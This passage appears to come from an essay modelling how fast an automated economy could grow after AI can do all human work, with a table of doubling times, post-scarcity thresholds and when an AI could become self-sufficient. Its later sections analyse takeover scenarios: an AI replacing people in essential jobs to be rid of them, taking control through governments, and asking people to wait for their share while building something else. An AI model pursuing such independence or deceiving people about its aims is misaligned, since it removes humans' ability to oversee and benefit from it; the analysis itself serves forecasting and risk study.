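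Comparing post-scarcity with the other thresholds requires a definite standard, such as giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American. Binder estimates that this would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries that cheap production might make popular. He thinks it would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, whereas Keynes expected up to three in a century.

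*The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* provides enough figures to place several milestones on one timeline. The clock starts when AI becomes able to do all human work, and the timeline rests on four further assumptions:

- Energy output stands in for total output, since every industry needs energy and it is among the slowest to grow.
- The whole world follows the path calculated for the United States.
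- Factories run around the clock.
- Production methods stay as they are, apart from machines replacing workers.

In the fast case, people consume no more than they do today, all other output goes into growth, and new factories start working as soon as investors pay for them. In the middle case, the economy reinvests half of its output, and new capital takes six months to start working. In the slow case, it reinvests 30 percent, and new capital takes a year.

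| Years after full automation | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reaches twice its present level | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Output has doubled within four years | 2.4 | about 4.5 | about 10 |
| Output reaches four times its present level | 3.8 | 6.6 | more than 10 |
| Output reaches ten times its present level | 5.2 | about 9 | more than 14 |
| Output has doubled within one year | 6 or 7 | never | never |

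The figures for two and four times present output come directly from the model, and the others are extrapolated from it. In the fast case, output reaches eight times its present level after 4.9 years. At the economy's top growth rate of 0.71 a year, the rest of the tenfold increase takes ln(10/8) / 0.71, or 0.3 years. In the middle case, the second doubling takes 2.3 years. If later doublings take just as long, output reaches ten times its present level in year 9.6. If they shorten to 20 months, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output, it gets there in year 8.8. The slow-case figure assumes that later doublings take at least as long as the second.

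The fast economy reaches a one-year doubling time surprisingly late, after output has passed ten times its present level. Even at its top growth rate, it takes 0.98 years to double. The other two economies never grow that quickly. All three might still transform the world within fifteen years or so, and the fast one would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's doubling test.

This order assumes that production methods don't change. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* estimates that an economy free to use cheaper and older methods could double in four to eight months. With those methods, output might double within a year well before it had grown tenfold. New technology could shorten the timeline further, since AI would have years to invent it. Shortages of particular parts, or countries that refused to automate, could lengthen it. Most of the world also starts with much less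 machinery per person than the United States.

Tenfold output would still not mean that everyone lived like a wealthy American. In the fast case, people consume no more in year 5.2 than they do now, which is only about 8 percent of what the economy then produces. The capacity exists, but nobody is any richer. For consumption to rise tenfold in an economy that reinvests half its output, total output must grow 16-fold, because people now consume about four-fifths of it:

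0.5 × 16 = 10 × 0.8.

That takes four doublings, and in the middle case the fourth ends in year 10 or 11. If the economy reinvested 90 percent, output would have to grow 80-fold. The calculation covers only total consumption. Whether everyone got a share would depend on who owned the machines and what governments required of the owners.

### Where self-sufficiency falls on the timeline

Self-sufficiency is harder to place on the timeline because nobody knows how much industry an AI would need. If Byrnes is right that a few capable robots could salvage parts and rebuild, an AI could be self-sufficient at the start of the timeline, before the economy had grown at all. It could be self-sufficient even earlier if it could do skilled repairs before it could do every job.

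Self-sufficiency comes later if an AI instead needs one robot for each person who now sustains it. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions of these people. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* forecasts more than 20 million robots around year 4. In the fast case, that would put self-sufficiency about a year before tenfold output, provided the robots are in the right places and can do the work. Delays would hold back robots along with everything else, but robots are a small part of the economy and could multiply much sooner than power stations.

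Self-sufficiency could also come after tenfold output if companies kept people in a few essential jobs that machines could do. In a world already full of robots, an AI that wanted to be rid of people could fairly quickly put machines in those jobs, so its remaining dependence on people would offer little protection.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when the process would start, not how long its later stages would take. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI could probably keep growing for centuries if a plague killed all humans in early 2036. If AI became able to do all human work in 2036 and was self-sufficient almost immediately, output would reach the tenfold mark in about 2045 in the middle case. Lee's median forecast of fifty years would move the start to about 2076 and tenfold output to about 2085.

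### What post-scarcity can and cannot show

Post-scarcity is most useful as a marker of who benefits from automation. If output had grown tenfold and most people were no better off, the gains might be going to an arms race, a few very rich owners, or an AI with its own goals. The share of output that reaches ordinary people would be a better measure of who benefits than total output or the price of a robot.

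Even that share would be ambiguous for years, because of the turnpike theorem in economics. Someone planning production over a long enough period does best to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, the early years therefore look almost the same whether the planner eventually wants electricity or shoes. They would also look much the same whether the planner wanted homes for everyone or an arsenal. A government or an AI that asked people to wait a few years for their share might be telling the truth, but production figures could not confirm it until the time came to switch.

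Post-scarcity would come too late to serve as a warning. In the middle case, tenfold output arrives about nine years after AI can do all human work, and AI might have been self-sufficient for most of that time. People could have lost control even earlier, since an AI acting through governments would not need robots. If the AI that took control did not care about people, post-scarcity would never arrive, because people would not have access to the plenty.

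Prices could be misleading. In the first years of an industrial boom, cars and building work might get more expensive, leading families to conclude that talk of abundance had been hype. A rapid rise in the output of machine tools and metals would be a much earlier sign, since those industries could double within months while electricity took years. It would show that machines were multiplying, but not who would eventually control them.
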